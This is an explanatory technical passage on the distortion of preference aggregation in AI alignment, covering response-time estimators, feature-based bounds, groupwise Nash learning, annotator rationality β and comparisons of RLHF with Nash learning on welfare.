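The drift-diffusion model is a standard model of decisions in psychology. While comparing x and y, a person accumulates evidence. The total starts at 0, fluctuates randomly and drifts towards x at rate u(x) − u(y). The person chooses x when the total reaches a boundary b, and y when it reaches −b. The chance of choosing x is then σ(2b(u(x) − u(y))), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

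At β = 5, the boundary is 2.5. The earlier example of a tie becomes:

| Share of people | Preference | Chance of choosing x | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | y, by 1 | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| 80% | x, by 0.1 | 62.2% | 6.1 |

Responses x and y each win half the time, but people who choose y take 4.7 units of time on average, while those who choose x take 6.1. The faster answers show that y's supporters have stronger preferences.

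To turn this into an estimate, Echenique and colleagues give each answer a weight that depends on its time t. For quick answers, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b. With b = 2.5, an answer after 1 unit of time counts for 2.1, one after 2 units counts for 0.85, and one after 6 units counts for 0.07. If the weights are positive for choices of x and negative for choices of y, their average is an unbiased estimate of x's average utility minus y's. In the example, x's average utility is 0.08 and y's is 0.20, so the estimate's expected value is −0.12. Echenique and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth weighting that gives an unbiased estimate for every strength of preference.

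The developer doesn't need to know b in advance, but b must be the same for everyone. This amounts to assuming a common β, which the bounds for noisy choices already require. The developer can estimate b from the fastest answers, because for large λ the average of e^(−λT) over all response times T shrinks roughly like e^(−b√(2λ)), whatever people's preferences. With n answers, the proof requires λ to grow more slowly than (ln n)², so the simplest estimate of b converges slowly. Comparing the averages at λ and 4λ cancels the largest part of the error.

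In tests on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, the method did about as well as one given the true boundary. Adding data eventually stopped improving an estimate based on choices alone, which remained biased.

Recording response times takes almost no effort, although standard preference datasets don't yet include them. But response time depends on more than strength of preference. Long responses take longer to read, and a hasty annotator can look like one with strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for reading time and for boundaries that differ between people. An annotator who knew that faster answers count for more could also exaggerate a preference by clicking at once. In the example, an answer after 1 unit of time counts for more than twice the largest possible difference in utility.

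### Known features

Features can also help a rule that receives only exact rankings and cannot choose which questions people answer. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge and colleagues again let utility be a weighted sum of d known features. Here the features of each response are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the same is true of each person's weights. They also assume that the responses are varied enough for some mixture of them to match any person's weights exactly.

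| What the rule sees | Best lottery | Best single winner |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and features | order √d | between order d² and order d³ |
| Rankings only | between order √d and order d | no bound known |

None of these bounds depends on the number of responses. If every response had its own feature, d would equal m and the model would be the unit-sum model, which is where the lower bounds come from.

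The best lottery adapts the stable lottery rule, which half the time draws uniformly from all m responses. That draw gives each person an expected utility of 1/m, which is tiny when there are many responses. Ge and colleagues replace it with a lottery whose average features are as close as possible, in KL divergence, to an even balance of 1/d on each of the d features. They prove that this gives everyone an expected utility of at least 1/d. The other half of the time, the rule still uses a stable lottery, but with committees of √d responses. The earlier proof then works with d in place of m, so the distortion is at most 2√d, regardless of the number of responses. With 25 features, for example, the bound is 10.

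To choose a single winner, the rule lists the response with the most of each of the d features, then holds a plurality vote among the listed responses. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the list includes a response with at least 1/d of that feature, so every voter gets a utility of at least 1/d² from their favourite on the list. The list has at most d responses, so the winner gets at least 1/d of the votes and its welfare is at least 1/d³. Ordinary plurality has no guarantee that depends on d alone, because near-duplicates can split the vote for a good response.

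A rule without access to the features can achieve distortion of at most 4d by drawing a committee of 2d responses from a stable lottery and picking a member at random. Random dictatorship also has a bound that depends only on d, of order d³. The harmonic rule has no such bound, because copies of a bad response collect points from everyone.

Adding duplicates doesn't weaken any of the bounds in d, which makes them better suited to language models than bounds in m. But they are still large for language models, which often represent text with thousands of features. For d = 4,096, the best lottery's bound is 128. These features can also be negative, which the theoretical model doesn't allow. A maximal lottery has a bound of 2.53 from Bradley–Terry comparisons at β = 5 without using any features. Features help much more when the developer can choose the questions, as in *Linear Social Choice with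 Few Queries*, where one exact comparison per person was enough to find the best response.

### Known groups

The methods so far choose one response, or one lottery, for all users. A developer who knows something about each user can give different users different responses. In the previous section's recipe example, the best single response was the dish without wine, which gave an average utility of 0.925. If the developer knows who doesn't drink, everyone can get their favourite dish, and average utility rises to 1.

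When groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately on each one. But a user may belong to several groups, such as parents, nurses and beginners in Spanish, and can still get only one answer. Treating every combination as a separate group doesn't work well, because 20 groups can form more than a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth solve this problem in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* with an algorithm called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It handles one prompt with m possible responses:

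1. Give each group its own lottery over responses, starting from the reference policy, and a weight.
2. When a user arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups they belong to, according to the weights.
3. Ask the user to compare two responses, one of them drawn from this mixture and the other drawn uniformly from the rest.
4. Update the lotteries and weights of that user's groups. Responses that do well against the current mixture become more likely, and groups whose lotteries do well gain weight. Then project each lottery back within the KL limit.
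5. After the last comparison, use the average of the mixtures from all rounds.

The resulting policy does nearly as well, within every group at once, as a Nash policy trained for that group alone. For each group, no fixed lottery within the KL limit can beat it on average by more than a margin ε, where the margin is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. The linearization lemma, averaged over the group, then gives

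W(policy) ≥ W(best lottery for the group) / D(β) − 2ε/β

where both welfare figures are averages over the group's members. With enough data, ε shrinks to zero and every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. Each user still makes only one comparison. The factor can't be improved in general, because group membership may reveal nothing about people's preferences, and the lower bound for a single population then applies.

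With T comparisons, a group that makes up a share p of the population has

ε = 8√z + 8z, where z = (m − 1)H/(Tp)

Here H is the KL limit plus terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups and very slowly with T. Suppose there are six responses, a KL limit of 0.5 and a required confidence of 95%, and that the smallest group has 10% of the users. To bring ε down to 0.1 for every group, which means that no rival beats the policy by more than 55 to 45, the formula requires:

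| Number of groups | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million |
| 1,000 | 6.6 million |

With a hundred times as many groups, the method needs less than twice as much data, but halving the smallest group's share doubles the number of comparisons needed. If the algorithm instead draws both responses uniformly at random, the factor m − 1, where m is the number of responses, becomes m(m − 1)/2, which triples the requirement for six responses. These are worst-case figures, and the method has worked with a few thousand people in a small test.

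The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. A person's shortfall is the utility of their favourite response minus the utility of the response they get. Comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so the linearization lemma also applies to shortfalls. With enough data, the policy's average shortfall within a group is therefore at most D(β) times that of the best lottery for the group. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it every time, the best lottery has no shortfall, so the policy has none either and its distortion is 1.

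Distortion can be low even if a group's members agree only approximately. Suppose β = 5, and that the members value their own favourites at 0.80 on average and the best common response at 0.78. The best common response then falls short by 0.02, so the policy falls short by at most 2.53 × 0.02, or about 0.05. The policy's welfare is therefore at least 0.749, and its distortion is at most 1.04. Nash learning has the same guarantee for the whole population, but whole populations rarely agree this closely. If the KL limit rules out the common favourite, the smallest achievable shortfall is larger and the bound is weaker, however closely the group agrees.

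Distortion can fall below 1 because the policy can give members of a group different answers, but is compared with the best single lottery for the whole group. If half of all users value only x, the other half value only y, and a user's groups identify which half they belong to, the best single lottery has average utility 0.5. A policy that gives everyone their favourite has average utility 1, so its distortion for the whole population is 0.5.

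The developer has to choose the groups before training and must know who belongs to each one, during training and whenever the model is used. The guarantee doesn't cover groups the developer didn't choose.

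## How much weight can the bounds bear in practice?

The distortion bounds hold for every possible population, but only if people choose and value responses as the models assume. They also measure only average utility in the worst case.

### When some people choose more consistently than others

The bound D(β) assumes that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that researchers often model this by giving each annotator their own β.

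Suppose half of the annotators are careful (β = 10) and value response x at 0.6 and y at 0.4. The other half are hasty (β = 1) and value x at 0.1 and y at 0.9. The careful half pick x 88% of the time and the hasty half pick it 31% of the time, so x wins 59.5% of comparisons even though its average utility is 0.35 and y's is 0.65.

The proof with two straight lines still works if everyone's β lies between a low value β₁ and a high value β₂. The steepest tangent comes from β₂ and the flattest chord from β₁, so a maximal lottery's distortion is at most

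β₂ / (4(σ(β₁) − 1/2))

| Range of β | Bound |
|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 2.53 |
| 4 to 6 | 3.11 |
| 1 to 10 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 to 10 | 100 |

With two responses, majority rule can come arbitrarily close to this loss when the people with the strongest preferences are also the least consistent in their answers. Moderate differences in β cause little loss, but the loss can be large when some people answer almost at random, because they have almost no influence on the result however much they have at stake.

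The exact shape of the choice curve matters less. The proof works for any curve that is symmetric around 1/2 and flattens as the difference in utility grows. If people pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of comparisons, the bound is 2.34 for the Bradley–Terry curve and 1.89 for a curve based on the normal distribution.

Shared biases are a more serious problem. Suppose everyone values x at 0.1 and y at 0, but y's confident tone makes it seem worth 0.2 more than it is. At β = 5, y wins 62% of comparisons. The distortion is infinite because y has no value to anyone, and more data makes the wrong choice more certain. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β to counter such biases, instead of treating it as one fixed measure of noise. To do this, a developer needs some way to tell which comparisons the bias affects.

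### What is β for real annotators?

The value of 4.6 that Gölz and colleagues use as an illustration comes from an assumed error rate of 1%, not from data. If e is the chance that someone picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1, then β = ln((1 − e)/e). Other error rates give:

| Error rate e | β | D(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 |
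| 0.01% | 9.21 | 4.61 |

The bound grows slowly as people become more accurate. Even if they make only one such error in 10,000 comparisons, it stays below 5.

Measuring the error rate is difficult because choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a known reward function. In the calibration phase of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the researchers give people a reward function, ask for feedback based on it, and find the β that makes the answers most probable. They say they chose this method for simplicity rather than practicality. People's consistency may also differ between applying a reward function they were given and judging responses for themselves.

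*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) instead estimates β from how often a person picks the worse of two options. The estimates for different people are on the same scale only if everyone compares the same pair. They also rely on everyone valuing the two options alike, which a developer can't assume when annotators disagree.

Slips can make β look too low. Suppose the true β is 10, but people click the wrong button 1% of the time. They then pick the worst response over the best about 1% of the time, which suggests a β of 4.6 and a bound of 2.34. Slips that are equally common for every pair don't change a maximal lottery, so the correct bound is still D(10), or 5.00. To separate slips from real doubt, a researcher would need pairs with different utility gaps, because slips are just as common when the gap is large.

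We also can't infer from a typical annotator's choices how much is at stake for others. Suppose a typical annotator picks the best response to a prompt over the worst 88% of the time, so that β times the difference in utility between the two responses is 2. The bound is D(2) = 1.31 if nobody has more at stake, but D(10) = 5.00 if a few users have five times as much at stake.

Reward models usually set β to 1, but we can't use that value in D(β) because the fitted rewards can take any size and so absorb the true β. A developer who treated 1 as an estimate of β would wrongly conclude that distortion is at most 1.08.

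### Whose preferences count for more?

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) models each person's choice probability using a personal β that multiplies the difference in utility. An annotator with β = 10 who prefers x by 0.2 and an annotator with β = 2 who prefers x by 1 both pick x 88% of the time, so we can't distinguish them by their choices alone.

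Assuming a common β therefore determines how utilities compare between people. It treats two people who choose with the same consistency as having the same amount at stake. This favours annotators who are decisive, attentive or fluent in the language of the responses over those who hesitate or work in a hurry, even if the result matters just as much to both groups.

Money offers one way to separate consistency from strength of preference. In the model of *Eliciting Truthful Feedback*, each option comes with a known payment. Paying a person one more unit of money for choosing an option raises the log-odds of that choice by the person's β, so their reaction to payments reveals β. But this method measures utility in money, which gives more weight to people who can easily afford to pay.

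Asking people to rate responses doesn't reliably show how strongly they prefer one to another either. *PEBS* (2026) reports that some annotators compress a scale from 0 to 100, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. If one person's ratings run from 40 to 60 and another's from 0 to 100, the second has five times as much influence on the average. The classical correction is partial pooling, which estimates each person's scale partly from their own ratings and partly from everyone else's. Rescaling the first person's ratings this way is right if they are only being cautious with numbers, but it exaggerates their preferences if they really care less.

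The classical conventions also favour some people over others. Suppose 45% of users value only x. The other 55% place no value on x, like y best and value z two thirds as much as y.

| Convention | Average utility of x | Average utility of y | Average utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Unit-range | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Under unit-sum, x is best, because people who like several responses have to divide their single point among them. Unit-range makes y best because it stretches even a tiny preference to the full scale, which favours people who hardly care. Both conventions are ways to give people equal influence, which is how Ge and colleagues interpret normalization.

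Gölz and colleagues let people have different amounts at stake, but their bound still requires an upper limit on each person's utility. If utilities could be as high as U instead of 1, the bound would be D(βU). At β = 5, this is 2.53 for U = 1 and 25 for U = 10, and it keeps growing with U. The limit therefore determines how much one person's interests can count. Without a limit, average utility has no useful guarantee, as the first section showed, so someone who rejects every limit has to choose a different aim.

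### Aims other than average utility

Halpern and colleagues give an example of two responses with the same average utility, 2. Response y has utility 2 for everyone, while z has 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. Nash welfare, the geometric mean, is 2 for y and √3, or about 1.73, for z, so the response that treats people equally is higher under Nash welfare.

Proportional fairness leads to the same choice. To score a response or lottery p, we average uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(p) over all people for each rival x, then take the largest average, where 1 is a perfect score.

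- If everyone gets y, half the people would have 1.5 times as much utility from z and the others half as much. These ratios average 1, so y has a perfect score.
- If everyone gets z, half would have two thirds as much utility from y and the others twice as much. The average is 1.33.

A perfect score protects groups in proportion to their size. For example, no rival can give every member of a tenth of the population more than ten times their current utility, because those members' ratios alone would then push the average above 1.

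Like Nash welfare, proportional fairness needs no common scale, because each ratio compares a person only with themselves. A bound on the proportional fairness score also bounds distortion for Nash welfare, because the geometric mean of the ratios is never larger than their average.

When rankings are complete, some lottery always keeps this score at most on the order of log m. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the lottery draws an alternative that person i ranks at least as high as x. Then uᵢ(p) is at least pᵢ(x) × uᵢ(x), so the ratio uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(p) is at most 1/pᵢ(x).

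Suppose an opponent draws x from some distribution. We can respond with a lottery that draws from the same distribution half the time and uniformly the other half. For any ranking person i might have, the expected value of 1/pᵢ(x) is then at most the integral of 2/(t + 1/m) from t = 0 to 1, which is 2 ln(m + 1). By the minimax theorem, a single lottery achieves this bound against every x. Ebadian and colleagues' bound for Nash welfare, 2(1 + ln 2m), grows at the same rate.

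With one noisy comparison per person, there is no such guarantee. Suppose there are 100 responses. Everyone values response a at 0.5. Half of the users value each of the other 99 at 1, and the other half value them at 0. Every win rate is 50%, so the data don't show which response is a. Any rule gives some response a probability of 1% or less, and in the worst case, that response is a. The users who value the other responses at 0 then have an expected utility of at most 0.005, and Nash welfare is at most 0.07, compared with 0.5 if everyone got a.

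This is a sevenfold loss, although all 100 responses have the same average utility. For large m, the loss grows in proportion to √m, whatever β is. The D(β) guarantee, which doesn't depend on the number of responses, therefore applies to average utility but not to Nash welfare. Gölz and colleagues leave open how to extend their model to fairness, and suggest proportional fairness as a possible starting point.

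### Keeping several rewards

A developer can also avoid reducing disagreement to a single reward. Halpern and colleagues describe pairwise calibrated rewards, a method that four of them introduced in 2025. It fits a small collection of reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the share of functions that score the first higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The method doesn't require annotators' identities or group memberships.

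Three weighted reward functions can together match all three win rates in the first section's cycle, which no single reward function can do. They rank the alternatives a > b > c (40% weight), b > c > a (35%) and c > a > b (25%).

The trained system can then show the user several answers, combine them into a consensus statement, pick the one that best fits the user's stated preferences, or draw one reward function at random and use it to choose the answer.

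These reward functions need not correspond to real groups of people. The two populations in the previous section's best-of-three example have the same win rates, so a collection that copies either population fits the win rates of both. Response b is the favourite of no function in the first collection and of half the functions in the second. Drawing a function at random can therefore give quite different answers, depending on which collection the fitting produces.

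The method also can't match win rates that no mixture of consistent rankings can produce, such as those in the later cycle, which added up to 210%. Matching the share of people who prefer each response doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. In the example of two towns choosing between a pool and a library, the method would produce the same collection of reward functions for both towns from exact votes, even though the better project was different in each.

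Other proposals keep one policy but protect particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* describes a method by Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami that maximizes average welfare while keeping each protected group above a minimum. A method by Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and co-authors minimizes the largest training loss of any group, but a group whose loss is below that maximum may still be far from the best result it could have had.

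### Average losses on paper

Researchers can study typical losses by drawing utilities at random. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) allows any set of rankings but draws all voters' utilities from the same distribution, subject to those rankings. The shared distribution removes the main cause of loss in the town that chose the pool, where the library's supporters cared much more than the pool's. In a big town where both groups' utilities came from the same distribution, the larger group's choice would almost always have the higher total utility. A small average loss in such a model therefore doesn't show that losses are small when one side cares more.

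Averages also depend on which welfare is the numerator of the ratio. This paper divides the welfare of the chosen alternative by that of the best one, so 1 is still perfect but lower values are worse. Inverting the ratio doesn't change which rule has the best worst case, but it can change which has the best average. Suppose one rule has distortion 1 in half of all elections and 5 in the other half, while another always has distortion 2. The second rule has the better average distortion (2 against 3), but the first has the better average when the ratio is inverted (0.6 against 0.5).

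| Rule | Average distortion | Average share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Always 2 | 2 | 50% |

The second rule has the lower average distortion, but the first secures more of the available welfare on average.

### Losses measured on real ratings

Boutilier and colleagues found low losses on real data from Jester, a public dataset in which about 70,000 people rated 100 jokes from −10 to 10. Real ratings preserve any link between what people prefer and how strongly they prefer it.

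*The distortion of distributed voting* (2019) used the same ratings to study elections held in separate districts. For each election, the researchers tried 100 random ways of drawing the districts and kept the one with the highest distortion. Over 1,000 simulations, average distortion was almost five times as high as without districts. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) extended the test to 20 rules. Both studies include range voting, which adds up the actual ratings and always finds the best joke when there is only one district. Its loss with several districts therefore comes from how they divide the voters, not from missing information about the voters' ratings.

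With such ratings, the researcher also has to choose which rating counts as zero utility, because the ratio depends on it. If two jokes have average ratings of 3 and 1, the ratio is 3 when a rating of 0 counts as zero utility, but 1.18 when −10 does.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth test preference learning directly in their groupwise paper. They used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 participants in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They treated rescaled ratings as utilities, generated one comparison from each person in the training data, and measured welfare from the ratings of people they had left out. They used six overlapping groups: everyone, people of particular ages, people of particular genders, people with particular levels of coffee expertise, people with children, and people who worked from home. In each run, they recorded the distortion for the worst-served group.

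A parallel study used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?". The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while playing 16 personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents.

| Method | Worst group, coffee | Worst group, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
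| Same method with one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform draw, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The simulated comparisons followed the ratings exactly, apart from ties, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. The groupwise method still came within about 8% of what the best single lottery could achieve for the worst-served group. When the test was repeated at β = 4, the method's factor was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers, compared with a theoretical factor of 2.07.

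For coffee, Nash learning served the worst-off group less well than no training. It raised average welfare for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Nash learning's guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so this result doesn't contradict it.

There was also little welfare to lose. Under the KL limit of 0.5, no lottery could serve any one coffee more than about 73% of the time. Even in the worst-served group, the best allowed lottery was only about 12% better than picking a coffee at random. In the other study, picking at random did much worse, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

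The evidence here mainly suggests that knowing people's groups can help when tastes differ between them. With a single group, the method's results were close to those of Nash learning, which supports this. But the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, partly to include groups with unusual tastes, so the gain may be smaller for other groups.

Neither study trained a language model or collected comparisons from people. A deployed language model has to generalize to new prompts and responses, and its users may make mistakes that don't follow any simple model. The second study is closer to the real task, but its ratings are one language model's simulation of people's preferences, not ratings from people.

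### Is RLHF worse than Nash learning in practice?

The main results of the coffee study don't include RLHF. Pásztor and colleagues compared RLHF with Nash learning, but they measured win rates, and a response can win most comparisons while having lower average utility. To compare the two methods on welfare, researchers would need to train both on the same comparisons and ask a separate group of users how much they value each model's responses. They would also need a way to put different users' answers on a common scale.

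A reward model's accuracy is not a good substitute for measuring how well the trained policy performs. *PEBS* cites a 2025 study that compared reward models' accuracy in predicting people's choices with the trained policies' performance on a test of personal preferences. The rank correlation was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

Some theoretical evidence favours RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits the size of the fitted rewards before the policy is trained. They trace the exponential loss described earlier to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. If the two distributions match, distortion is of order β, as it is for Nash learning. If they differ, distortion is of order βB in a representative range of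 KL penalties, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of how many times more common a response is in one distribution than in the other.

B is a logarithm, so even a large mismatch has a limited effect. B is 4.6 if responses differ in frequency by a factor of up to 100, and 13.8 if they differ by a factor of up to a million. In the earlier example, RLHF lost a factor of 490 when the reference policy produced the most common response in the data with probability 10^(−400), which makes B about 921. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. These results give the loss only up to a constant factor, so they don't show which method does better at a realistic β, where a factor of two could matter more than the rate of growth.
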